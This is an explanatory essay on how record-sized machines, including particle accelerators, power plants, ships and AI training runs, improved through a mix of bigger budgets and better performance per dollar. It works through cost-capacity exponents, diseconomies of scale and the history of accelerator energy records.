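# Progress by building bigger: particle accelerators, power turbines, telescopes, ships, aircraft and AI training runs

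## How spending and efficiency combine in a performance curve

Several twentieth-century technologies improved largely because individual machines got bigger. Physicists built accelerators of ever higher energy, power companies ordered larger steam turbines, shipyards launched larger tankers, and astronomers raised money for wider telescopes. Each new record holder usually cost more than the last. Artificial intelligence (AI) has followed a similar path since about 2010, with developers using more computing, and spending more on it, to train each leading model. The older histories may therefore offer some guide to how long such growth can continue and how it stops. Using them requires separating how much was spent from how much performance each dollar bought, since both can raise a performance curve.

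A *unit* is one machine or installation, such as an accelerator, a turbine with its generator, a ship, or a training run, which is the single long computation that produces an AI model. *Unit size* is the capacity of one unit in a measure that suits it, such as megawatts for a turbine, metres of aperture for a telescope, tonnes for a ship and arithmetic operations for a training run. A *record curve* plots the largest or best unit built so far against time. It can rise or stay level but never fall, even if every later unit is smaller than the record holder.

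### The identity and a worked example

The whole subject rests on one line of bookkeeping:

performance of the largest unit = money spent on it × performance per dollar

By definition, performance equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. This lets us work out what share of a rise in performance came from larger budgets and what share from better value, because the growth factors multiply and their logarithms therefore add.

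Suppose the performance of the best unit improves 100-fold in 20 years, while performance per dollar improves 5-fold. Spending per unit must then have grown 20-fold, because 5 × 20 = 100. If the first unit cost 10 million dollars, the last cost 200 million. Performance grew by about 26 per cent a year, performance per dollar by 8 per cent and spending by 16 per cent. A 100-fold rise is 2 powers of ten, of which efficiency contributed 0.7 and spending 1.3, so spending accounts for 65 per cent of the growth. Growth that comes mostly from spending is called *budget-driven growth*.

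The same calculation works for real machines, but whether a curve counts as budget-driven can depend on the price index used. Tigner, in *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?* (2001), estimated that the energy of the largest proton accelerators had risen almost 2,000-fold in 40 years while the cost per unit of energy fell tenfold, which made each new facility about 200 times as expensive in nominal dollars. He attributed a factor of ten of that increase to inflation, so real spending rose nearer 20-fold, and spending's share of the growth in energy drops from about 70 per cent to about 40.

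### What happens when spending stops growing

Suppose that in year 20 the sponsor in the toy example decides not to spend more than 200 million dollars, while engineers keep improving performance per dollar at the same pace.

| | Spending per unit | Performance per dollar | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million dollars | 1 | 1 |
| Year 20 | 200 million dollars | 5 | 100 |
| Year 40, spending still growing | 4 billion dollars | 25 | 10,000 |
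| Year 40, spending flat since year 20 | 200 million dollars | 25 | 500 |

On the usual logarithmic plot, the line bends to a gentler slope, with performance doubling every 8 to 9 years instead of every 3. The engineers are doing exactly as well as they did before, though anyone who saw only the record curve might conclude that they had run out of ideas. The third row of the table shows why the steep slope was always temporary. Another 20 years at that rate would raise the price of one unit to 80 billion dollars, and sooner or later a sponsor will refuse to pay a price that grows faster than its income.

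Transistors followed a very different curve because *Moore's law*, the regular shrinking of circuits on a chip, cut the cost of making each one by 20 to 30 per cent a year on average, according to the economics paper *Measuring Moore's Law*. At those rates, a fixed budget buys between 90 and 1,250 times as many transistors after 20 years. However, Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* says the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation of chips.

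### When size itself changes the price

The toy example assumes that efficiency improves over time, but it can also improve with size. Engineers describe this with a *cost-capacity exponent*, the *n* in the rule that cost is proportional to capacity raised to the power *n*. If *n* is 0.6, a unit with twice the capacity costs about 1.5 times as much, so each megawatt or tonne of capacity costs about 24 per cent less, a saving called an *economy of unit scale*. If *n* is 1, size makes no difference to the cost per megawatt. If *n* is 1.2, the doubled unit costs 2.3 times as much and each megawatt costs 15 per cent more.

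The exponent makes the identity harder to interpret. At an exponent of 0.65, a unit with 100 times the capacity costs 20 times as much. Those are the numbers in the toy example, so its gains could have come from size alone, with no technical progress. With enough money, the builders could have designed the last machine on the first day. Both explanations fit the first 20 years equally well. If the budget stays flat after that, a technology that improves with time reaches 500 by year 40, while one that improves only with size stays at 100. Most real cases presumably mix the two, and separating them takes data on units of different sizes from the same date, or of the same size from different dates. A list of record holders is not enough, because size and date rise together.

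Manufacturers fund research partly from sales, so if orders for large units stopped, performance per dollar could also improve more slowly. In that case, the flat-budget row of the table would be too optimistic.

### Four ways a curve can end

The simplest way for growth to end is for the sponsor to refuse to pay for the next unit. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been the most energetic accelerator in the world. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in Physics Today, maintained that the project had met every technical challenge, and that its cost rose mainly because Congress kept providing less money each year than the schedule required, which prolonged the work. Weinberg had lobbied for the machine and was not a neutral witness, but Tigner also put the limits set by physics and electrical power far above any machine then running, and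 thought that a collider costing around 1 billion dollars, instead of many times that, might well have survived. In this case the spending term of the identity stalls while the efficiency term can keep rising, and the curve could steepen again if a richer or more willing sponsor appeared.

Larger units may also work worse. A *diseconomy of scale* is a rise in cost per unit of useful output when a single unit becomes larger. The word "useful" matters because a unit can deliver much less than its rated capacity. For example, a large generator might cost 10 per cent less per megawatt than a small one but run only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the small one. Its capital cost per megawatt-hour delivered would then be about 9 per cent higher. It could still set a record for rated capacity, so a curve of rated capacity can climb for years after building larger units stops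 making economic sense. More spending does not fix this unless it pays for the research that would make the large machine reliable.

Customers can stop wanting large units that still work well. If a large ship carries cargo for 20 per cent less per tonne than a smaller one when both are full, it loses that advantage once it sails less than 80 per cent full while the smaller ship stays full. Ports, routes and the size of a typical order then matter more than the ship's engineering. Buyers no longer value what the curve measures, or no longer want it in such large units, even though neither term of the identity has failed.

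A different design may also provide the same service at lower cost. It may be a new kind of large machine, or many small ones that benefit from an *economy of numbers*, the fall in unit cost that comes from making many identical items. The shape of the record curve then depends on whether one plots a single technique or all of them together. Physics Today (1973) showed accelerator energies rising by a factor of at least 100,000 in forty years, as new techniques replaced those that had reached their limits. The cost per unit of energy fell almost as fast as energy rose. The curve for any one technique would have ended, while the highest energy available to physicists kept rising.

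These endings overlap in practice. A sponsor may refuse funding because the latest unit performed badly, and customers may leave because a rival design has appeared. It still matters which cause came first, because a curve that stopped for lack of money is little evidence of whether a larger machine would have worked.

### Why AI training runs invite the comparison

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown through both higher spending and more computing per dollar. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5 a year. Computing per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to 5, though the periods differ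 and some of the agreement must be luck.

On those figures spending supplied nearly four-fifths of the growth. Other series give somewhat less:

- *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) started from a doubling of compute every six months, or 16-fold in two years. Chips double in efficiency over the same two years, which leaves an 8-fold rise in spending to explain the rest, three-quarters of the growth.
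- Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied the machines instead of the runs. The performance of the leading systems rose 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025 and their hardware cost 1.9 times, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3 times a year, and spending accounts for 70 per cent.
- Two separate estimates from Epoch AI, 4.4 times a year for compute since 2010, and Epoch AI, 2.4 times a year for spending on large runs, together imply about three-fifths. They too cover different periods.

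So the share is uncertain, but every one of these estimates makes AI training a case of budget-driven growth.

Counting every faster chip as a gain in value overstates the efficiency term. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, but some of the gain per chip belongs with spending because the better chips cost more. In a comparison by Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 of 2016 at 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Epoch AI also split the annual growth of training compute into faster chips (a factor of 1.41), more chips (1.69) and longer runs (1.53). Longer runs belong mostly with spending because, although they need no larger machine, they use more of the machine's working life and more electricity.

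If spending per run stopped growing and chips kept improving at the recent pace, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) made this argument early. Compute for the largest experiments was then growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Nearly all the growth therefore had to come from budgets, and Carey expected a return to the slow pace of Moore's law once budgets could grow no further. His dates assumed tenfold yearly growth, about twice the rate Epoch AI gives for the years since 2020, but the mechanism does not depend on those dates.

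Compute, however, is an input. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* notes that algorithms have also become more efficient, so a given amount of compute now trains a better model. The identity above leaves out this third factor, so a bend in the compute curve need not produce an equal bend in what the models can do. Collision energy is similarly incomplete as a measure of an accelerator's performance. Tigner explained that as the energy rises, the beams must also produce collisions at a rate that grows with the square of the energy, or the interesting events become too rare to study.

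### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of record can settle how such curves end.

- Engineering theory derives cost-capacity exponents from geometry and materials, and can show why a larger unit ought to be cheaper per unit of capacity, and where that should reverse.
- Cost records of accelerators and telescopes can show how budgets and efficiency moved over decades, although the projects are few and their accounts do not all include the same things.
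- Plant statistics cover many turbines and power stations in ordinary service, which makes them the best place to look for large units that break down more often.
- With tankers, airliners and wind turbines, market histories can reveal what buyers did when offered something bigger, but several causes usually act at once.
- Comparisons across many technologies guard against choosing only the curves that ended.
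- National accounts set the price of the largest projects against a country's income, and so show what societies have been willing to pay, which may be less than the most they could pay.
- Cost estimates for AI training runs can place them on the same scale as those projects, with wide margins where companies publish little.
- Forecasts can spell out what would have to hold for the growth to continue, and they are only as good as the trends and assumptions behind them.

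## Engineering theory: why larger units are cheaper per unit of capacity, and where that reverses

Engineers who need a price for a machine that does not yet exist often start from one that does. They take the cost C0 and the capacity S0 of the existing unit, and estimate the cost C of a unit of capacity S as

C = C0 × (S/S0)^n

where n is the cost-capacity exponent. Chemical engineers traditionally set n at 0.6 and call this the *six-tenths rule*. Moore (1959), in *Economies of Scale*, was already discussing it alongside evidence from metal processing, chemicals and minerals. NETL's *Capital Cost Scaling Methodology* (2019), a guideline from a US government energy laboratory, suggests that the general method is still in everyday use.

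At n = 0.6, doubling a unit's size multiplies its cost by 1.52, so the cost per unit of capacity falls by 24 per cent. Small differences in n have a large effect on cost estimates extrapolated to much larger units. A unit ten times the size costs 4.0 times as much at n = 0.6 and 6.3 times as much at n = 0.8.

### Surfaces, volumes and fixed costs

The usual explanation for an exponent near 0.6 is geometric. If all the lengths of a tank are multiplied by k, its wall area grows as k² and its volume as k³. If cost is proportional to wall area, it grows as volume to the power 2/3, so doubling the volume raises the cost by 59 per cent. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins Examining Economies of Scale* demonstrates this with a folded paper cup, whose size depends only on the width of the sheet. AIChE's *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* derives the same exponent from what Galileo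 called the square-cube law.

The cup example works because a larger sheet of paper is no thicker than a small one, but a larger pressure vessel needs a thicker wall. A spherical steel vessel of radius r, holding gas at pressure p, needs a wall of thickness pr/2σ, where σ is the stress the metal can safely bear. Multiplying by the surface area, 4πr², gives a metal volume of 2πpr³/σ. This grows as the cube of the radius, as fast as the contents do, so n is 1 for the metal and a larger vessel saves none per unit of capacity. Eric Dahlgren and Klaus Lackner of Columbia University questioned the simple explanation of the two-thirds rule in a 2012 paper, and wall thickness is the obvious objection to it. The economist Bela Gold called the surface-and-volume view "simple-minded" in a chapter for Buzacott, Cantley and colleagues' *Scale in Production Systems* (1982). He thought it might hold for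 hollow shells such as tanks, furnaces, boilers and pipes, but not for industrial plant in general.

Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from First Principles* lists a cost exponent of 0.5 for industrial boilers at four working pressures, from 15 to 600 pounds per square inch. The high-pressure boilers cost 50% more than the low-pressure ones, as thicker walls would suggest. But if wall thickness governed how cost rises with size, the exponent should move towards 1 as the pressure rises, and it doesn't change. These may be rounded handbook values, so they deserve some caution. Still, 0.5 is lower than even the two-thirds expected of a vessel like the paper cup, whose walls stay the same thickness as it grows. Something other than geometry must be contributing.

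Fixed costs are the most likely reason larger units are cheaper per unit of capacity. *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (Shiltsev, 2014) reproduces a cost curve for power plants that starts well above zero, because a builder has to assemble an organisation of people and equipment before adding the first megawatt. Design, management and control instruments cost much the same for a small unit as for a large one. Suppose a unit costs 100, of which 40 is fixed and 60 grows in proportion to capacity. Doubling its capacity raises the cost to 160, a respectable economy of scale in which cost rises as capacity to the power 0.68. Going from ten times the original capacity to twenty times raises the cost from 640 to 1,240, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.95 and almost no further saving per unit of capacity.

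The two explanations fit the same data over a modest range but predict different savings for larger units. A thin shell saves the same percentage with every doubling in size, while the savings from spreading fixed costs shrink toward zero as the unit grows.

### What engineers have measured

| Capital cost of | Exponent n | Saving per unit of capacity when size doubles | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
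| Industrial boilers | 0.5 | 29% | Process Engineering |
| Power transformers | about 0.5 | 29% | Shiltsev |
| Japanese ethylene plants | about 0.6 | 24% | Buzacott and colleagues |
| Blowers and fans | 0.68 | 20% | Process Engineering |
| Distillation-type columns with trays | 0.73 | 17% | Process Engineering |
| Soviet thermal power stations, 200 to 2,400 MW | 0.79 | 13% | Calculated from figures in Buzacott and colleagues |
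| US fossil-fuelled generating units, 1968–77 | 0.84 | 10% | Buzacott and colleagues |
| Tunnels, by length | 0.4 to 1 | 34% to nothing | Shiltsev |

Single pieces of equipment tend to have lower exponents than the power stations they go into, partly because a plant is a mixture of components that scale differently. AIChE's *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* recommends splitting a plant's cost into components, deciding how each would scale, and blending the results. For a small change in size, the blended exponent is the average of the components' exponents, weighted by their shares of the cost. Process Engineering works through one plant this way and arrives at 0.64. Jackson argues in *Power Rule* that whatever holds for each item of equipment must hold for the whole plant, since a plant is only an assemblage of equipment. That is true only if each item gets bigger. If an owner doubles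 a plant by buying twice as many pumps of the same size, the exponent for pumps is 1. Gold could find no source of savings in a plant that tripled its output by adding two copies of itself.

The American figure deserves more trust than most, because J. C. Fisher of General Electric, who contributed it to the same volume as Gold, tried to separate the effect of size from that of date. He studied only 120 units of a single steam technology that entered service between 1968 and 1977, and used regression to control for inflation, region, fuel, ownership and the order in which units were built at each site. The resulting exponent was 0.84, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.98. Doubling the size cuts cost per unit of capacity by 18 per cent at the low end of that interval and by almost nothing at the high end.

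The order in which units were built at a power station affected their cost more than their size did. Doubling a unit's size cut the cost per kilowatt by 10 per cent, while the second unit at a station cost about 28 per cent less per kilowatt than the first, presumably because the first unit's cost included the roads, buildings and connections that both used.

Capital is also only part of a product's cost. In Lau and Tamura's Japanese ethylene study, labour requirements did not rise detectably with plant size, while energy and raw material use rose in proportion to output. Suppose capital makes up 30 per cent of the cost of a tonne, labour 10 per cent, and energy and feedstock the other 60. Doubling the plant's size would then cut the total cost per tonne by about 12 per cent, half the percentage saving on capital alone. Gold made the same point about American steel, where depreciation and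 interest were roughly a tenth of total cost, so halving the investment per tonne of capacity would have made steel only 5 per cent cheaper.

### How much lost running time cancels the saving

A larger unit's cost advantage depends on its *availability*, the share of the time it is able to operate. Capital cost per unit of output is proportional to C/(S × A), where C is capital cost, S is capacity and A is availability. If C is proportional to S^n, the saving from doubling capacity disappears when availability falls to 2^(n−1) times its former level.

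With n = 0.6 and a small unit that is available 80 per cent of the time, the larger unit breaks even at 0.76 × 80, or about 61 per cent availability. With n = 0.9, the break-even is about 75 per cent, and one extra month of repairs a year would erase the larger unit's advantage. Fisher's central estimate of n = 0.84 puts the break-even at 72 per cent, but his confidence interval gives a range of 65 to 79 per cent. From his data alone, an engineer could not tell whether a large unit with 72 per cent availability would be cheaper per unit of output than the small one. Fisher divided construction cost by the *capacity factor*, the output a unit actually delivers as a share of what it would deliver at full power all year, and reported that this factor fell as units grew.

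The calculation includes only capital costs. An idle unit burns no fuel, which slightly reduces the loss, but its owner may have to buy replacement power at a higher price.

### Causes of reversal

Weight sets the oldest physical limit on size. Buzacott and colleagues use an example from biology. The strength of an animal's leg grows with its cross-section, while the weight it carries grows with the body's volume, so a larger animal needs disproportionately thick legs. Likewise, a column doubled in every dimension carries eight times the weight on four times the area, which doubles the stress. As the stress nears what steel or concrete can bear, the designer must either thicken the supports, which adds more weight, or pay for a stronger material. Better materials allow larger structures, so the limit is not a fixed size.

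Building bigger is less economical for machines whose output depends on an area. A wind turbine captures energy in proportion to the area its blades sweep, and a telescope gathers light in proportion to the area of its mirror. If a designer enlarges every dimension in the same proportion, output grows as the square of length and weight as the cube. If cost were proportional to weight, n would be 1.5, and a machine with twice the output would cost 2.8 times as much, or 41 per cent more per unit of output. Designers of blades and telescopes therefore have to keep finding lighter structures to hold n down.

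A record-sized unit is also a prototype. Gold guessed that an increase in scale reuses 80 to 95 per cent of existing technical knowledge, and seldom all of it. Unforeseen faults would probably come from the part that is new. Published exponents are little help with such a unit because, as Buzacott and colleagues complain, the tables usually omit the range of sizes behind them, so an engineer may extrapolate beyond that range without knowing it.

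A large unit takes more capacity out of service when it breaks down, even if it breaks down no more often than a small one. For example, 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity could come from two units of 500 or ten of 100, with each unit available 90 per cent of the time and failing independently. Average available capacity is 900 megawatts in both cases, but at least half the capacity is missing 19 per cent of the time with two units and less than 0.2 per cent of the time with ten. The owner of the large units therefore needs more reserve capacity, and the price of the units does not include the cost of that reserve.

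Construction time also costs money. If a builder spends evenly over the project and pays 8 per cent interest, the interest adds about 17 per cent to the cost of a four-year job and about 38 per cent to that of an eight-year job. A unit that is twice the size and takes eight years to build instead of four would keep only about 11 percentage points of its 24 per cent saving. Building two small units one after the other would also take eight years, but the first could start earning money after four.

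Buzacott and colleagues observed that the pressures towards larger size come mostly from a firm's own technology and management, and the pressures towards smaller size mostly from its surroundings. From 1950 to 1970 technology changed quickly while the surroundings changed slowly and economies grew steadily, so scale increased. Afterwards the surroundings became less predictable than the technology.

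Large units are less attractive when demand is uncertain, because the owner must buy all the capacity at once. Suppose a utility needs one small unit now and may need another in five years. At n = 0.6, a double-sized unit costs 1.52 times as much as a small one. If the utility instead buys one small unit now and a second in five years, the second costs 0.68 times the price of a small unit in today's money, at a discount rate of 8 per cent. The large unit is the better choice only if the chance of needing the extra capacity is above 76 per cent. At n = 0.9 it is never the better choice, even if the demand is certain. Large units are easier to justify in fast-growing markets, where demand fills them sooner. This is consistent with Simmonds's finding that the largest single plant in the Canadian and US chemical industries usually kept pace with the growth of the market.

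Transport can work against size too. A dairy that doubles its output in a district where the farms are equally dense must collect milk from twice the area, so its average haul becomes 1.4 times as long. At some size the extra transport costs should cancel the savings on processing, but that size may be very large. *Analysis of Factors Affecting Least-Cost Size of Plant* (1970) added up collection, processing and distribution costs for American milk plants and grain elevators. In both trades the total cost per unit was still falling at the largest plants observed, where it was 20 to 30 per cent lower than at average plants. Site limits tend to be more abrupt. When Boeing considered a 620-seat aircraft in the late 1970s, it expected the constraint to be airports rather than aircraft technology.

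### Many small units instead

If these penalties add up, an owner might do better with many small units. Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013) made the most ambitious case for this in *Small Modular Infrastructure*. They argued that learning from mass production generally matches the capital savings of size. In their case study of US electricity generation, they found that larger units save on operating costs mainly by using less labour, and argued that cheap automation can remove the need for that labour in small units. Small units also give the owner more freedom over where to put them, how to run them and when to pay for them. They concluded that, with the technology of the time, economies of numbers "may well dominate" economies of unit scale.

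Among the Soviet power stations, the 2,400-megawatt station needed 76 per cent fewer staff per megawatt than the 200-megawatt one, a much larger saving than the 40 per cent fall in capital cost. Most of this labour advantage disappears if a small station needs no one on site, although someone still has to travel round and repair the machines.

Whether large or small machines need less capital per kilowatt depends on how much is saved by building them bigger and how much by making more of them. Under the six-tenths rule, each doubling of size cuts the cost per kilowatt by 24 per cent, so a single 1,000-kilowatt machine would cost about 6 per cent as much per kilowatt as the first 1-kilowatt machine. Suppose each doubling of the number of small machines made cuts the price of the next by 20 per cent. The thousandth would then cost about 11 per cent as much as the first, and the first thousand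 would average 16 per cent, so anyone who replaced one large machine with a thousand small ones from a new factory would pay about two and a half times as much. But the factory can keep selling to other customers, and after about 5,300 small machines, which together have the capacity of just over five large ones, the next would cost the same per kilowatt as the first large machine.

Makers of large machines can learn too. If their costs also fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of the number made, the large machine would stay about 1.7 times cheaper per kilowatt when both kinds had reached the same total capacity. At that rate, the savings from making many small units equal the savings from size when n is 0.68, and exceed them when n is higher. Of the four kinds of equipment in the table, blowers and fans are at that value and columns with trays are slightly above it, while boilers and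 transformers, at about 0.5, are still cheaper per unit of capacity when built large. The case for small units is strongest where large ones are few and custom-built, because their makers learn little from one that they can apply to the next.

There are reasons to doubt the 20 per cent figure. Gold disliked learning curves because they credit cumulative production with improvements that may come from better materials, new equipment or a different mix of products. Healey, who studied how energy models represent technical progress, pointed out that units often grew over the years in which costs fell, so an ordinary learning rate includes savings that came from size. Anyone who uses such a rate to argue for small units is therefore crediting them with savings that came from building larger ones.

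Computing set the precedent for building large installations from small parts. *Building Small* (2012), Columbia Business School's account of the same research, describes how supercomputer builders spent years making more powerful specialised machines, until in the mid-1990s it became cheaper to combine mass-produced processors and memory from the personal computer industry. AI training clusters follow this pattern, and much of their recent growth has come from adding chips. Apart from the cost of connecting them, the cost of identical chips rises almost in proportion to their number (an exponent close to 1), so surfaces and volumes have little to do with the price of a larger cluster. The savings come mainly from the number of chips the industry makes.

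The case for small units applies only to services that can be divided among them. A thousand small generators can feed one grid, and two ships can carry the oil of one larger ship, but two colliders of 7 tera-electronvolts cannot produce a single collision at 14, however cheap they are. Training runs are more like colliders than generators, since two models trained with half the computing each are not the same product as one trained with all of it. In such cases, making parts in large numbers can make them cheaper, but many small units cannot replace the large one.

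### Why the turning point is hard to calculate

Engineers can use theory to predict whether each of these effects raises or lowers the cost per unit of capacity, and usually what power of size it scales with. The size beyond which larger units cost more per unit of capacity depends on how large each effect is at the start, which engineers rarely know precisely.

A last example shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose 90 per cent of a unit's cost follows the six-tenths rule, and 10 per cent is for structure whose cost rises with the power 1.5. If the original unit has size 1 and costs 1, cost per unit of capacity at size S is

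0.9 × S^−0.4 + 0.1 × S^0.5

The cost per unit of capacity falls until the unit is about 9 times its original size, then rises. At that point it is 33 per cent below the starting cost. If the structure had made up 5 per cent of the original cost instead of 10, the turning point would have been at about 21 times the original size, and with 20 per cent it would have been below 4 times. Few builders could distinguish a 5 per cent share from a 10 per cent share in the accounts of a complex project.

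The encyclopaedia article *Economies of Scale* explains that a plant that has exhausted its economies of scale can do no better than repeat units of the cheapest size on the same site, which keeps the cost per unit of capacity level. It is hard to tell when units have passed that size, because costs change little around it. In the 10 per cent example, a unit half or twice the cheapest size costs only about 5 per cent more per unit of capacity. Fisher's confidence interval for the effect of a single doubling was several times as wide as that difference, so cost records of similar quality could leave the cheapest size uncertain by a factor of four.

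## Energy records and facility costs of particle accelerators

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to drive charged particles, such as protons or electrons, to almost the speed of light. The particles then collide with a target or with each other, and part of the energy of each collision turns into new particles. Heavier particles take more energy to create. Physicists measure this energy in electronvolts. An MeV is a million electronvolts, a GeV is a billion and a TeV is a trillion. For about sixty years, physicists reached higher energies mostly by building bigger machines.

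### The Livingston plot

In 1954 M. Stanley Livingston, who had helped to build the first cyclotron, published a chart of accelerator energies against time, with energy on a logarithmic scale. Physicists have updated this *Livingston plot* ever since. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, his main finding was that the record energy rose tenfold every six years, or 47 per cent a year. Livingston described the outer edge of the points as "remarkably close to a straight line" (quoted by the blogger beamjockey in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, 2009).

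That straight line is the envelope of shorter curves, one for each accelerator technique. Panofsky and Breidenbach (1999), in *Accelerators and detectors*, describe how each technique reached its limit and another replaced it.

Some of the earliest accelerators pushed particles through a single large voltage. This method stopped working above about 10 MeV because the equipment could not hold the voltage. In the *cyclotron*, which Livingston and Ernest Lawrence first ran in 1931, a magnet bends the particles' path into a spiral, so that they cross the same modest voltage repeatedly. At low speeds every circuit takes the same time, so a voltage that alternates at a fixed rate always pushes at the right moment. Near the speed of light, extra energy barely raises a particle's speed but still widens its path, so each circuit takes longer and the pushes fall out of step with the particles.

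In the mid-1940s, Vladimir Veksler and Edwin McMillan independently worked out how to keep particles in step as they gain energy. This led to the *synchrotron*, in which the magnetic field strengthens as the energy rises, to hold the particles on a circle of fixed size. A synchrotron also needs much less iron than a cyclotron. A cyclotron's magnet has to cover the particles' whole spiral, so its weight grows roughly as the cube of the radius, while a synchrotron needs only a thin ring of magnets, whose weight grows roughly in proportion to the radius. Since the energy of a fast particle in a given magnetic field is proportional to the radius of its circle, the cost-capacity exponent for magnets fell from about 3 to about 1.

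*Strong focusing*, invented in the early 1950s, alternates magnets that squeeze the beam in one direction with magnets that squeeze it in the other. This makes the beam much narrower, so the magnets around it can be smaller. *Colliders*, which followed in the 1960s, send two beams into each other head-on.

The plot shows that a new technique arrived each time an older one levelled off, but it doesn't show that this was inevitable. Tigner (1981), in *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, pointed out that physicists knew what colliding beams could do long before they had the technology to build them. If developing that technology had taken ten years longer, the line might have had a flat stretch.

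### Two measures of energy

When a fast proton hits a stationary one, the debris keeps moving forward, and that motion takes up most of the energy. Only the rest, called the *centre-of-mass energy*, can make new particles. It is about √(2mE) when a proton of high energy E hits a stationary proton, where m, the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, is 0.94 GeV. Two equal beams that meet head-on have no overall forward motion, so their whole energy, 2E, is available. The Tevatron, at Fermilab in the US, reached 0.98 TeV per beam. Its head-on collisions therefore had a centre-of-mass energy of 1,960 GeV, 46 times the 43 GeV available when one such beam hits a stationary proton.

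Livingston could plot beam energy because all the machines of his day fired at stationary targets. Later versions of the chart plot each collider at the energy a single beam would need to produce the same centre-of-mass energy by hitting a stationary proton. This fixed-target equivalent grows as the square of the centre-of-mass energy. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a design centre-of-mass energy of 14 TeV. Symmetry, which had to print a correction after leaving out an explanation of the conversion, gave the LHC's fixed-target equivalent as nearly 100,000 TeV.

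A collider's fixed-target equivalent rises as the square of its centre-of-mass energy, so its slope on a logarithmic chart is twice as steep. Between a 1 MeV machine of the early 1930s and the LHC, the fixed-target equivalent rises 100 billion-fold and the centre-of-mass energy about 30 million-fold. *High Energy Physics Horizons* (1973), a talk from the Stanford accelerator laboratory, still found a tenfold rise every six years, with colliders counted at their fixed-target equivalent. Tigner's 2001 article used centre-of-mass energy and gave the earlier pace as almost 100-fold every 25 years. That is tenfold every 12 or 13 years, or 20 per cent a year, which is almost exactly half of Livingston's slope.

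AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) took the points from a Cornell physics course's version of the plot and converted them into particle energy and centre-of-mass energy. No machine jumped more than ten years ahead of the previous trend on either measure, even with the introduction of colliding beams. However, ten years of progress at Tigner's pace is a sixfold rise, so this test would miss a technique that suddenly raised the record fivefold.

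Centre-of-mass energy still overstates the effective energy of proton machines, because a proton is a bundle of smaller particles and the interesting collisions happen between those. Tigner divided a proton collider's energy by six before comparing it with an electron machine, which brings the LHC down to about 2.3 TeV. The plot also omits *luminosity*, which sets how often the particles collide. Panofsky and Breidenbach found that luminosity had not kept up with the square of the energy. A machine at the top of the chart may therefore produce fewer of the events physicists built it to find.

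### Spending and savings over forty years

In Tigner's 2001 figures, proton energy rose almost 2,000-fold over 40 years. Facility costs rose about 200-fold and energy per dollar about 10-fold, or 20-fold and 100-fold after inflation. The real cost of a frontier machine therefore rose about 8 per cent a year, while the real cost of each GeV fell about 11 per cent a year. The factor of 2,000 presumably includes the LHC, since the Tevatron's collision energy is only about 260 times what a 30 GeV proton synchrotron of 1960 could produce. If so, the most expensive machine in the series was one that CERN had only begun to build when he wrote.

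Whether this counts as budget-driven growth depends on the measure of energy as well as the price index. In fixed-target equivalents, the energy of the same machines would rise 4 million-fold for the same money. Spending's share of the growth would halve, from about 70 to 35 per cent before adjusting for inflation and from about 40 to 20 per cent after. Centre-of-mass energy is the better measure because it is the energy available to make new particles. Estimates over longer periods are even less precise. In 1981 Tigner thought that the cost per unit of beam energy had fallen by six orders of magnitude in 50 years, whereas Panofsky and Breidenbach, who covered more years, put the fall at four.

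The savings came partly from theory, which let designers get the same beam from less material, and partly from cheaper materials. In Tigner's time, magnet steel stayed at about 1 dollar a kilogram for many years despite inflation. Between 1982 and 2001, the price of superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance, fell by about two-thirds for the same current and length. Other industries supplied better electronics and computers. But physicists also demanded more of each machine. Early on, almost any beam at full energy gave enough data, while later colliders needed intense, extremely fine beams and more elaborate vacuum, radio-frequency and control systems.

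American physicists did not have a much larger budget to cover the 20-fold rise in real spending per machine. Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that US spending on high-energy physics fell from $660 million in 1970 to $600 million in 1988, at constant prices. Physicists could keep raising the energy record only by concentrating their money on fewer machines. Tigner had warned of this in 1981, adding that each new machine would take a growing share of the field's resources even if costs kept falling at the old rate. By 2001, many physicists suspected that the world could support only one large linear collider. Shiltsev (2017), in *Considerations on Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC*, counted seven colliders of all types in operation in 2016, down from nine two decades earlier.

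Tigner concluded that the limits were economic and social. He estimated that electrical power would not constrain electron colliders below tens of TeV or proton accelerators below hundreds of TeV. Shiltsev's 2017 article sets a stricter limit of 100 TeV for circular proton colliders, because above that energy protons on a curved path would radiate away too much power. Both limits are far above the LHC's energy. Among the social causes, Tigner blamed physicists for leaving accelerator design to specialists, and also noted sponsors' dislike of open-ended commitments. Only about 3 per cent of the US field's resources went into research on new ways to accelerate particles. Tigner wanted more of this research and had led the design group for the Superconducting Super Collider, so he had reasons to think the obstacles could be removed.

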